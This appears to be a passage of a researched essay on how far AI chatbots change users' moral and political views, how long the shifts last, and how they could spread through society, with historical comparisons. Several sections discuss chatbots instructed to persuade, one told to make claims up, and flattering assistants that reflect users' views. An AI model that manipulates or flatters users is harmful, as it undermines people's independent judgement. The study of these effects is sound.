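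These results do not show whether a chatbot does anything that a good human persuader could not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

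The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters, who moved them 8.3, and 8.2 points further than the ordinary members of the public. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of humans. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and send them as slowly.

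### How much of the shift remains

There is much less evidence on how long these shifts last. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) describes one of the earliest follow-ups, in which Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and that this reduction had not changed significantly two months later. The later political studies found that the effects faded considerably. The table lists every result with a follow-up.

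| Study | Topic | First effect | Share remaining | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral scenarios | 0.5 points more lenient or 1.25 points stricter, on a 9-point scale | All of it, before allowing for drift in the control ratings | 14 to 16 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 9.4 points out of 100, averaged over all models and instructions | 36 to 42% (GPT-4o only) | 1 month |
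| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | US presidential candidates | About 2 to 4 points out of 100 among opponents | About a third | 1 month |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 20% fall in belief | No significant fading | 2 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI | British policy proposals | 12.9 points out of 100 | 14% | 5 to 10 months |
| The same study: human persuaders | British policy proposals | 7.3 points out of 100 | 5%, not distinguishable from zero | 5 to 10 months |
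| The same study: AI fundraising | Donations from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more than the control group | Not detectable | About 4.5 months |

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policy proposals, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but they found no sign that uneven dropout explained the AI's lead.

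The AI's effect probably did not fade at a steady rate over the ten months, after which 14 per cent of it remained. A steady rate would imply a half-life of between three and four months, with nothing measurable left after a few years. But in the 2025 experiments, about 60 per cent of the shift disappeared in the first month, and at that rate less than a thousandth would have remained after ten months. These were different experiments with different models, but together they suggest that a shift fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

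The long-run forecast depends heavily on the shape of that curve. If every tenfold increase in time removes the same proportion of the remaining shift, then on these figures about 5 per cent of the original shift, or a little over half a point out of 100, would remain after ten years. But two measurements from separate experiments can't establish such a curve, and nobody has followed participants for long enough to check it.

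The conspiracy result shows that changes in opinion don't always fade. This may be because most conspiracy theories rest on factual claims, and someone who has seen why a claim is false has little reason to return to it. A view on taxation, by contrast, depends on weighing many considerations, and the ones the chatbot left out will come up again. Moral views could resemble either. A person who disregards the welfare of fish because they believe fish feel no pain might change their mind for good after reading the evidence, whereas someone who accepts that fish feel pain but thinks it unimportant has no factual mistake for the chatbot to correct.

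### Why people change their minds

In the political experiments, the amount of information the AI gave was the best predictor of how much it persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. In the 2026 study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, but only about 12 when the researchers made it write at human length and pace.

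Participants in the 2026 study mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. In the 2025 study, the instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But inaccuracy itself does not seem to have made them more persuasive, since a model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

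A chatbot could change a moral judgment without adding any facts. The scenarios used by Teng and colleagues were a sentence long and left little to look up, and their chatbot worked mainly by directing attention to the harm done or to the excuses for it. Many everyday moral disagreements are about which of these deserves more weight. The 2025 study gives some support to the view that chatbots persuade only through information, which might make moral views that don't depend on facts hard to shift. In that study, moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and asks people to reflect on their own experience.

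People may also accept a recommendation simply because somebody made it. Landes and colleagues call this deference, as opposed to changing one's mind after evaluating the reasons. In an earlier experiment, Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that people moved towards a chatbot's ready-made advice on the trolley problem, in which you can sacrifice one person to save several. Landes and colleagues later used ordinary dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 when a stranger would pay $300.

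In their first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, in favour of either the selfish or the altruistic option. Some were told that ChatGPT wrote the advice, and others that a philosopher with a PhD did. People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than those who read the altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy and reliable.

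In the second study, 490 people first used a chatbot that gave either sensible advice or nonsense. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the nonsense chatbot recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Both chatbots then gave the same advice on the laptop dilemma or a similar one, and it was as persuasive from the nonsense chatbot as from the sensible one. On average, participants' answers changed by 18.5 points.

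These two studies seem to show that people respond to the advice rather than the adviser. The third complicates that conclusion, because a recommendation with no reasons was as persuasive as one with good reasons, and only absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to individual answers, provided that nothing in them looks obviously wrong. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar gap between trust and behaviour among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

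Deference makes people easier to influence, but the effect may not last as long. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that attitudes people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner. They expected the AI's effect might therefore fade faster than the humans', since its long, rapid messages left little time to think of objections. The AI's effect did not fade faster, but the AI in that study gave plenty of reasons. Landes and colleagues' first two studies tested participants only within a single session, so they can't show whether advice that people simply defer to has any effect a month later.

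A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. In the *Nature* study, talking to a chatbot that supported the participant's own candidate had little effect, perhaps because participants already supported that candidate strongly. But a flattering chatbot could still keep people from changing their minds if they would otherwise have taken the question to someone who disagreed. None of these experiments measured that effect, because doing so would require following people who did not change their minds and estimating how many would otherwise have changed them.

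Repeated contact may matter most, and it is the least studied of these routes. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each conversation moves their view one point in the same direction, and 40 per cent of any shift remains a month later. Their total shift would level off at about 1.7 points just after each conversation. Later conversations might instead add less because the arguments are no longer new, or more because people come to rely on the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research.

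In that example, the opinion lasts only because the chatbot keeps renewing it. If new models stop expressing the view, the person's opinion drifts back within months. Whether later systems inherit moral views therefore matters even for people already persuaded. It also means that the half-life of one conversation's effect is a poor guide to how long the total effect will last.

### Persuaders and ordinary assistants

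In almost all of these experiments, the AI had instructions to change people's minds in a chosen direction. Some chatbots outside experiments also have such instructions, for instance in political campaigns. But most conversations are with general-purpose assistants that have tendencies without such a goal. For example, ChatGPT may mention the suffering of fish in an answer about a poisoned fish farm, though it has no instructions to change the user's views about fish.

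Writing assistants are closer to ordinary use, because the user is trying to finish a piece of writing, not debate anyone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a later study of how people write with AI, notes that writers are often unaware of the assistant's influence when their views shift in this way. Awareness may not help much, either. According to Teng and colleagues, an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found that biased writing assistants shifted attitudes on social issues even when users had been warned about the bias.

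Researchers had given even these assistants their bias. *IssueBench* (2025) instead measures the leanings that models show when nobody has asked for any. Its 2.5 million prompts combine 212 political issues with thousands of templates drawn from real requests for help with writing. It was motivated by the concern that a widely used model that tended to write negatively about AI regulation, for example, could turn its users and eventually society against regulation. But it measures only what models write, so it doesn't show whether readers change their minds.

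The effect of one conversation with an ordinary assistant must therefore mostly be inferred, and it is probably smaller than the figures in the table. An assistant that gives both sides of an argument makes claims that push the user in opposite directions, and one that mentions a consideration in passing makes very few claims. But there are reasons to expect some effect. People often ask an assistant for advice because they haven't decided, and the experiments by Landes and colleagues suggest that a recommendation alone can sway them. People may also be less resistant to an assistant without an obvious agenda than to a chatbot that openly promotes a candidate.

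Ordinary assistants also have a far larger audience. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. An average shift of a tenth of a point would be too small to detect in most laboratory experiments, but across so many people it could amount to more change than any campaign chatbot has produced. To detect it, researchers would need to randomly assign people to assistants with different default views, let them ask whatever they liked for months, and measure their opinions well after they stopped. None of the experiments described here did this.

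### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Most participants in the political studies were paid online survey-takers. In the 2026 study they earned about £12 an hour, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a survey, few people would read dozens of claims about a policy they had not asked about. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers, and add in the second that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. This objection applies most to political chatbots that have to find an audience. It applies less to assistants, because users start those conversations themselves, though usually to get help with a task.

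People may also change their survey answers without changing their behaviour. A survey that finds more concern for fish, for example, may be poor evidence of what people will eat. In a fundraising experiment in the 2026 study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI's arguments increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did, at least when little was at stake. But when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any effect. Earlier work that they cite found that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and Teng and colleagues' participants changed their moral ratings without consistently changing the punishment they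 recommended.

Participants may also guess what the researchers want and give it to them, which psychologists call a demand effect. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Those in Teng and colleagues' experiment rated the same scenario before and after a five-minute discussion, and some may have thought they were supposed to change their answer. The long follow-up is the best reply to this objection, because a person is unlikely to remember ten months later which way a chatbot had argued and still want to please the researchers. The remaining 1.9 points are therefore more likely to reflect a change of opinion than the original 12.9, part of which could have been compliance.

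The effect of competing influences is harder to assess. During an experiment, participants hear only from the chatbot, but afterwards they hear from friends, newspapers and perhaps another chatbot with different views. The follow-ups include some of this, since participants returned to their normal lives for months, and these other influences may partly explain why the effects faded. The follow-ups don't include an organised response, however. If every side in a dispute had an equally persuasive AI, much of the influence might cancel out.

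Finally, people who don't ask a chatbot usually find an answer somewhere else. Another study that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that conversational AI increases political knowledge about as effectively as searching the internet. If a user would have found much the same facts through a search engine and drawn the same conclusion, the chatbot made almost no difference, however persuasive it was. It is likely to make more difference when it raises something the user would not have thought to look up. For example, someone who asks about the ethics of poisoning a neighbour's fish farm will probably learn about the harm to the neighbour from any source, but may not learn about the harm to the fish unless the chatbot raises it.

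## How individual changes become changes in public opinion

The argument's third premise is that changes in users' moral views spread to the wider society. Users are already a good part of that society. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, which would be about one in nine people alive, though many of them may never ask a moral question. How far public opinion moves depends on whether chatbots push their users in the same direction, and on how people and AI systems then influence each other.

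### Adding up and cancelling out

In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 60 million use a chatbot. A year of conversations moves each user's concern for fish by one point on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on public opinion depends heavily on the direction of those shifts.

| What the chatbots do | Change in the national average |
|---|---|
| All push towards more concern | Up 0.6 points |
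| The market leader, with 60% of users, pushes towards more concern and its rivals push towards less | Up 0.12 points |
| Two equally popular chatbots push in opposite directions | None |
| Each chatbot pushes its user further towards the side they already favour, and users are evenly split | None |
| Each user gets a push in a random direction | Typically less than 0.0001 points |

The last row resembles a world in which everyone asks a different friend. Sixty million random pushes average out to almost nothing, but if the pushes are identical, the average is as large as each one. If opinions follow a bell curve around 50, with about two thirds of people between 25 and 75, a rise of 0.6 points moves just under a million adults across the midpoint. That could decide a close referendum but would not change the outcome of most votes. In the fourth row, nobody changes sides, but the two camps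 of users end up two points further apart.

Real chatbots probably do a mixture of these things. Leading models share broad moral priorities but disagree on many particular dilemmas, and a flattering chatbot mostly repeats its user's opinion. There is some evidence that different models push users in the same direction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), cites two relevant studies. L. H. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the answers of various language models. Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that models' default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Users elsewhere may therefore be pulled towards those countries' views whichever model they choose.

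It is less clear whether people's own ideas and opinions are becoming more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), who found that language models made people's creative ideas more similar, and Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that opinions became less diverse. But the paper adds that such evidence comes from laboratory settings unlike everyday use.

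Assistants that adapt to individual users could still push those users' opinions in a common direction if they also learn from each other. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two people who never meet, each with a personal assistant that learns its user's values. When the assistants also learned from each other's output, and did so faster than they learned from their users, their values converged and stayed some distance from their users' values. Real assistants could converge in a similar way, since developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote.

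### Popularity and early movers

Users also talk to non-users. If people simply average their views with those of the people they know, these conversations spread the effect without increasing the average change in opinion. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the strength of social influence makes no difference to the average view, provided that everyone faces the same circumstances and any two people who know each other influence each other equally. In the invented country, the 40 million non-users would gain some concern for fish and the users would lose the same total amount, until everyone had moved by 0.6 points.

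The result changes if some people have far more influence than others. In another of their simulations, a tenth of the population had assistants with outdated models of their values. In an ordinary network, this held back the population's adaptation by about a tenth. The effect was far larger when a few people had most of the connections and their assistants were among the outdated ones. A chatbot that sways teachers or journalists could likewise have a larger effect than its number of users suggests.

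Something can also become more popular because it is already popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

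In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose independently. The songs that became popular also differed between worlds by more than chance differences in taste could explain. Both effects grew when the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity.

Quality still mattered, if the independent group's choices measure it fairly. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If the same is true of moral views, a sceptic could be right that some views will never prevail but wrong that only one can.

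Even the unpredictability may have been temporary. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, points out that some people resist the crowd and choose what they think is best. Each such choice makes the better option look a little more popular, which persuades others to choose it, and it may eventually take the lead. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports that van de Rijt reanalysed the music data and found the eight worlds converging towards the result without social influence, as they would if there were only one stable outcome. If good arguments help a moral view as quality helps a song, the effect of a chatbot's early push in the wrong direction would fade.

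Macy and colleagues applied the same design to politics. In their first experiment, 2,271 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, said whether they agreed with 20 statements on subjects such as robot lawyers and cryptocurrencies. The researchers had chosen statements on which the parties had hardly taken sides. In eight of ten worlds, each statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely to agree with it and in red if Republicans had. In the other two worlds, participants did not see this information.

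The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement averaged about 8 to 10 percentage points without the information and 21 to 29 points with it. Which party was more favourable to a statement was also largely arbitrary. On 13 of the 20 statements, it was Democrats in some worlds and Republicans in others. Between any two worlds, the parties had swapped places on a statement 49 per cent of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

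The first ten people to answer had a lot of influence. Their partisan split correlated at 0.67 with the split among everyone who followed, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. The split in the worlds without information, which measures how much a statement appeals to each party on its merits, correlated at only 0.18 (a later passage gives 0.43).

A second experiment with 2,310 people reversed this order. The later answers correlated at 0.42 with the first ten answers and at 0.69 with the answers in the worlds without information. Participants competed for a $100 prize by predicting which party would agree with each statement, and they first had to choose an explanation for their party's position. The researchers expected this design to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it. One plausible reason is that participants were thinking about the content of each statement and paying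 less attention to the crowd. Chatbots that help people think through a question might therefore make opinion less dependent on who happened to speak first.

Both experiments are good evidence for path dependence, because similar groups facing identical choices reached different outcomes. They are much weaker evidence that the differences last. Participants took part once, and nobody asked them later whether they still held the same opinion. Macy and colleagues saw no sign that their worlds were converging, but they accept that this might have changed if the experiment had continued indefinitely.

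Their design also made a reversal unlikely. Participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a few dissenters did not change what the next person saw. The researchers defend this as realistic, since most people know which party supports a policy without knowing the exact figures. The design may be less realistic for moral questions on which no party has a position.

Early movers determined which party favoured a statement, but the reported measures don't show whether they changed how many people favoured it overall. If chatbots made concern for fish a Democratic cause in one history and a Republican cause in another, national support might be the same in both.

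Deep moral convictions are harder to change through social influence than opinions about robot lawyers. Macy and colleagues accept that strong religious, cultural and ideological commitments shape people's views on issues like reproductive rights. They conclude that outcomes become unpredictable only when social influence is stronger than a position's own appeal. It rarely is for someone who has opposed abortion since childhood. Changing such a view can also mean falling out with family or leaving a church, whereas downloading a song has no such consequences.

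On the other hand, social influence is also much stronger outside the laboratory. Neither experiment included conversation, news coverage or campaigns, and both research groups expect these would have increased the effect. Macy and colleagues cite the political scientist John Zaller, who described how President Nixon's wage and price controls in 1971 led ordinary Republicans to reverse their position on such controls. A chatbot could play a similar role on a moral question that few people have considered, because it may answer millions of people before any politician or church has taken a side.

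### Learning from the people they teach

A chatbot can learn opinions from the people it influences and then pass them on to others. Developers train new models on web text, some of it written with a chatbot's help, and on data about which answers users prefer. Qiu and colleagues argue that this loop could make a whole population converge on one belief. They call the result lock-in, where one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle.

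In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number, such as the proportion of fish species that can feel pain. In each round, everyone makes an observation with some random error and keeps a running average of their own observations. Each person combines this average with the AI's latest estimate, giving more weight to whichever is reported to be more precise. The AI does the same with the estimates of all the people. The people don't talk to each other.

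The AI multiplies the precision that each person claims by λ₁, its trust in people, and each person multiplies the precision that the AI claims by λ₂, their trust in the AI. A value of 1 means accepting the claimed precision in full, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth of what was claimed.

The trouble is that people treat the AI as an independent source, when its estimate already contains theirs. They count their own evidence twice, report the result to the AI with greater confidence, and hear it back again. If *N* is the number of people plus the AI, the group is certain to miss the truth when

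(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence is multiplied on each pass around the loop. The AI adds up the confidence of *N* − 1 people, discounted by λ₁, and each of them takes in the total, discounted by λ₂. If the factor is above 1, this recycled confidence grows exponentially. New observations accumulate only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no influence, and random errors from the early rounds determine what everyone believes. If the factor is 1 or below, the group eventually finds the truth. In simulations with the factor set at 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a wrong number.

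With 100 people and one AI, the condition holds whenever both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. With hundreds of millions of users, it looks almost certain to hold, but Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each individual less weight as a group gets larger. If the AI gave all its users together only as much weight as one fully trusted person, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

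Several other things would break the loop. Users might realise that the AI is repeating their own opinions and discount what it says. Fact-checking helps, as do abilities that an AI gets from sources other than people. In the model, the collapse lasts only as long as the loop. Each person keeps an uncontaminated record of their own observations, so if everyone stopped consulting the AI, they would return to that record and move towards the truth again. Real people keep no such record, so they would probably recover more slowly.

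The model also assumes that there is a right answer and that observations point towards it. That assumption may fit the question of whether fish feel pain better than the question of how much their pain matters. If nothing in experience favours one answer to the second question, a population caught in the loop would be even less likely to escape it.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, using a small OpenAI model to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read all their opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the range. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court, two opposed camps merged into one within 200 rounds.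 But every simulated person was a copy of the same model, with instructions about how far to trust the authority, so the convergence may reflect that model's tendencies more than how people behave.

Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations, which covers 167,062 people over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts that users mentioned and measured how varied these concepts were, concentrating on those related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, new versions were associated with a fall in all six measures of variety, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

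Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They could have occurred without a loop if a new version was better at certain tasks and attracted more conversations about them. The measure also records what people talk about, not what they believe. A million users who discussed only abortion would score very low on variety, even if they completely disagreed about it.

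### The trust trap

Tomašev and colleagues model the opposite kind of assistant, one that learns its user's values and reflects them back. In their equations, a person's values are a point in space, and so are the values that best suit current social conditions. The second point keeps moving as technology and the economy change. Experience pulls people towards it, at a rate *w*. The assistant pulls them towards its own picture of their values, with strength α. That picture is always slightly out of date, because the assistant revises it at a limited rate λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the trust values in Qiu's model.) If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, people end up behind them by

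lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + α / λ)

Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is *v* / *w*. At the paper's standard settings α and λ are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag.

The trust trap arises because people in the model decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches their values, not by whether those values still suit the world. If the world changes and neither the person nor the assistant adapts, their values still match, so the person sees no reason to stop using it. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any mismatch between them. In one simulation of a sudden, extreme change in conditions, people with a weak assistant soon adapted, while those with a strong one remained poorly adapted and kept using it heavily.

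The word "trap" overstates what the basic equations imply. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effects of any single shock eventually die away. If conditions stop changing, the assistant's picture of its user catches up, its influence disappears, and people's values settle exactly where they would have without it. In terms of the long-run argument, the assistant's effect washes out after a delay. The basic equations also don't let the assistant's influence grow as people use it more or come to trust it more.

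Two extensions of the model produce larger effects. In one, institutions follow public opinion, so when people change slowly, the conditions they are adapting to also change more slowly. Society then falls further behind where it would otherwise have been. In the other, the developer gives every assistant the same fixed set of values. For example, circumstances might favour a value of +1 for one group and −1 for another, while the developer's value is 0. At the paper's standard settings, if the assistants give the developer's values as much weight as their users', the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. This halves the difference between the groups, even if they never meet. The difference returns if later developers remove this influence.

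The model leaves out much that matters over longer periods. Nobody in it is born or dies, everyone has an assistant, and all the assistants work the same way. An assistant that updated its picture quickly would remove most of the lag. People who listened only to others with similar views could form separate clusters, which the basic version doesn't allow. The model also assumes that values should move toward whatever current conditions reward. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this can be wrong, and that assistants that hold people to their old values might protect them when a society begins to abandon human rights.

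### When moral AI makes people less moral

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes how AI systems that behave well could weaken good values instead of spreading them. In its model, AI agents act for people in business and other dealings, and no one persuades anyone.

In the model, people meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which both do well if they cooperate but each can gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. Some people are selfish and always cheat if they can. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation and are willing to cooperate if they think their partner probably will. Nobody can see which type their partner is. Each person chooses either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, and their partner can see which one they chose. The model assumes that whichever type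 of person earns more money becomes more common over time.

In the paper's numerical illustration, two people who cooperate earn 3 each and two who cheat each other earn 1 each. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat earns 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, they don't trust strangers enough to cooperate, so everybody cheats and earns 1. With AI, the paper's formulas imply that 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators choose the moral version. Its visible promise makes other conditional cooperators willing to cooperate with them, and conditional cooperators' average earnings rise to about 1.3. Selfish people's earnings rise further, to about 2.1, because they can now cheat everyone who made the promise.

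Everyone is better off at first, but selfish people do better than cooperators, so selfishness spreads. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards one in six, at which point nobody has a reason to choose the moral AI. By then cooperation has disappeared, along with more than half of the people who were disposed to cooperate. Nothing in the model brings them back. In the other two models, people's views recover if the AI's influence stops, but in this one the damage to their preferences remains after people stop using the AI.

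The result depends on the model's rule that money determines which preferences spread. Parents, schools and religions also pass on values, and many of them teach cooperation even when it isn't profitable. If they had enough influence, the decline could stop or reverse. Ao and Wu also stress that individuals in the model never become more selfish. Only the mix of people changes, which would probably take much longer than it takes a chatbot to change someone's mind.

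In the model, three changes to the technology affect how far the decline goes. If people can see a partner's choice of AI only half the time, the moral version loses its appeal sooner, and in the numerical example the decline stops at one in three. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user cheat, it stays attractive for longer and the decline goes slightly further. A right to refuse a partner after seeing which AI they use can prevent the decline altogether. Everyone may then choose the moral version and avoid anyone who doesn't, so both types earn the same and neither spreads. But the same rules also allow outcomes in which selfish people earn more, and the model does not determine which outcome a society would reach.

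## How long earlier changes in moral opinion have lasted

The longest follow-up of people persuaded by a chatbot covers about ten months. Any event that fixes society's course could be decades away, and only history offers evidence over periods that long. Collapsed dictatorships come closest to the ideal case, which would be an influence that changed the moral views of millions of people and then suddenly stopped, followed by many years of surveys.

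### Two German regimes

Under the Nazis, German schools used the whole curriculum to teach racial hatred. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006, covering 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, to find out how many of those children still held antisemitic views. The paper counted people as committed antisemites if they chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

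About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6 per cent of people born in other decades. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, the difference was 5.8 percentage points. Men born in the 1920s were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites, although most had spent longer in Nazi schools than people born in the 1930s. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical had died in the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's own army, which had very heavy casualties. They found that fewer men of that age had survived in places with more antisemitic activity, which supports this explanation.

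Nobody ran such a survey in 1945, so we don't know how fast the effect faded, but it can't have been very fast. The two surveys took place an average of 56 years after the war. With a half-life of ten years, an effect that still measured 5.8 points would have started at about 280 points, which is impossible. The half-life was about 18 years if Nazi rule originally raised the share of committed antisemites by 50 points, and about 27 years if it raised the share by 25 points.

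Birth dates alone don't prove that Nazi teaching was the cause, because the same children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation. Differences between places are more informative. The 1930s generation stood out most where antisemitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912. It did not stand out more where people had more radios or cinema seats, or where more of them had joined the Nazi party. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that indoctrination worked best when it confirmed existing prejudices, and that schools and youth groups probably mattered more than the media. They inferred the role of schools partly by elimination, because no town was without Nazi schools to serve as a comparison.

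The effect also seems to have reached people who never went to school under the Nazis. In towns where the 1930s generation was especially antisemitic, people born after 1945 were also more antisemitic, including those born after 1975. In an earlier analysis of the same surveys, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found evidence that parents had passed these attitudes to their children.

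Even so, German society as a whole moved far from what the Nazis had taught. Only about 3 or 4 per cent of people born after 1950 were committed antisemites. Many people seem to have kept their childhood prejudices for life, but those prejudices became rarer through cohort replacement, as older generations died and younger ones with different views took their place. An opinion can therefore fade from a society much faster than it fades from the people who hold it.

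East Germany is a second case. Its people lived under communism for up to 45 years before reunification in 1990. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared East and West Germans' views on whether the state should be responsible for the financial security of groups such as the sick, the old and the unemployed. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to say that it should. The gap was widest among older people, who had spent more of their lives under communism, which suggests that the regime caused it. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 3.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the group in need. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would close in one to two generations.

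That estimate now looks too short. The same survey, the German Socio-Economic Panel, repeated its questions in 2017. The gap on support for the unemployed had kept closing quickly, but the gap on support for the sick had fallen only from 11.3 to 9.8 points in fifteen years. At these rates, the gap on the sick would take another 98 years to disappear, and the gap on support for the old would take 144. The early figures imply a half-life of roughly ten years, and the later ones about 70 years for views on the sick. Chatbots' effects on opinion also seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly, though over months instead of decades.

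After 2002 the gap narrowed mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. On support for the unemployed, it shrank by 6.8 points among all respondents but by only half a point among those who answered in all three years. Germans born in the 1990s to a parent from the East were still more likely to favour the state on all five survey questions, though the difference was statistically clear on only two. Once parents' origins were taken into account, being born in the East made no consistent difference.

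However, the cause may not have ended completely in 1990. Reunification brought high unemployment to the East, which could itself make people want more help from the state. Allowing for regional unemployment narrows the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

### Influence that leaves something behind

Both regimes had years to influence people. A much weaker influence may also have effects that outlast it if it changes what people see or do afterwards. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found signs of this on X (formerly Twitter). In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on one of two feeds, assigned at random. The algorithmic feed chose posts for the user, while the chronological feed showed the latest posts from accounts the user already followed. In total, 4,965 people completed the experiment.

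Switching the algorithm on made people more conservative on current issues. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration. Their party loyalties did not change. Switching the algorithm off for existing users had no detectable effect on their political views, which suggests that its effects can last after it is switched off.

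The researchers attribute this to some users starting to follow conservative activists whose posts the algorithm had shown them. Posts from accounts a user follows also appear in the chronological feed. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of comparable people who had not.

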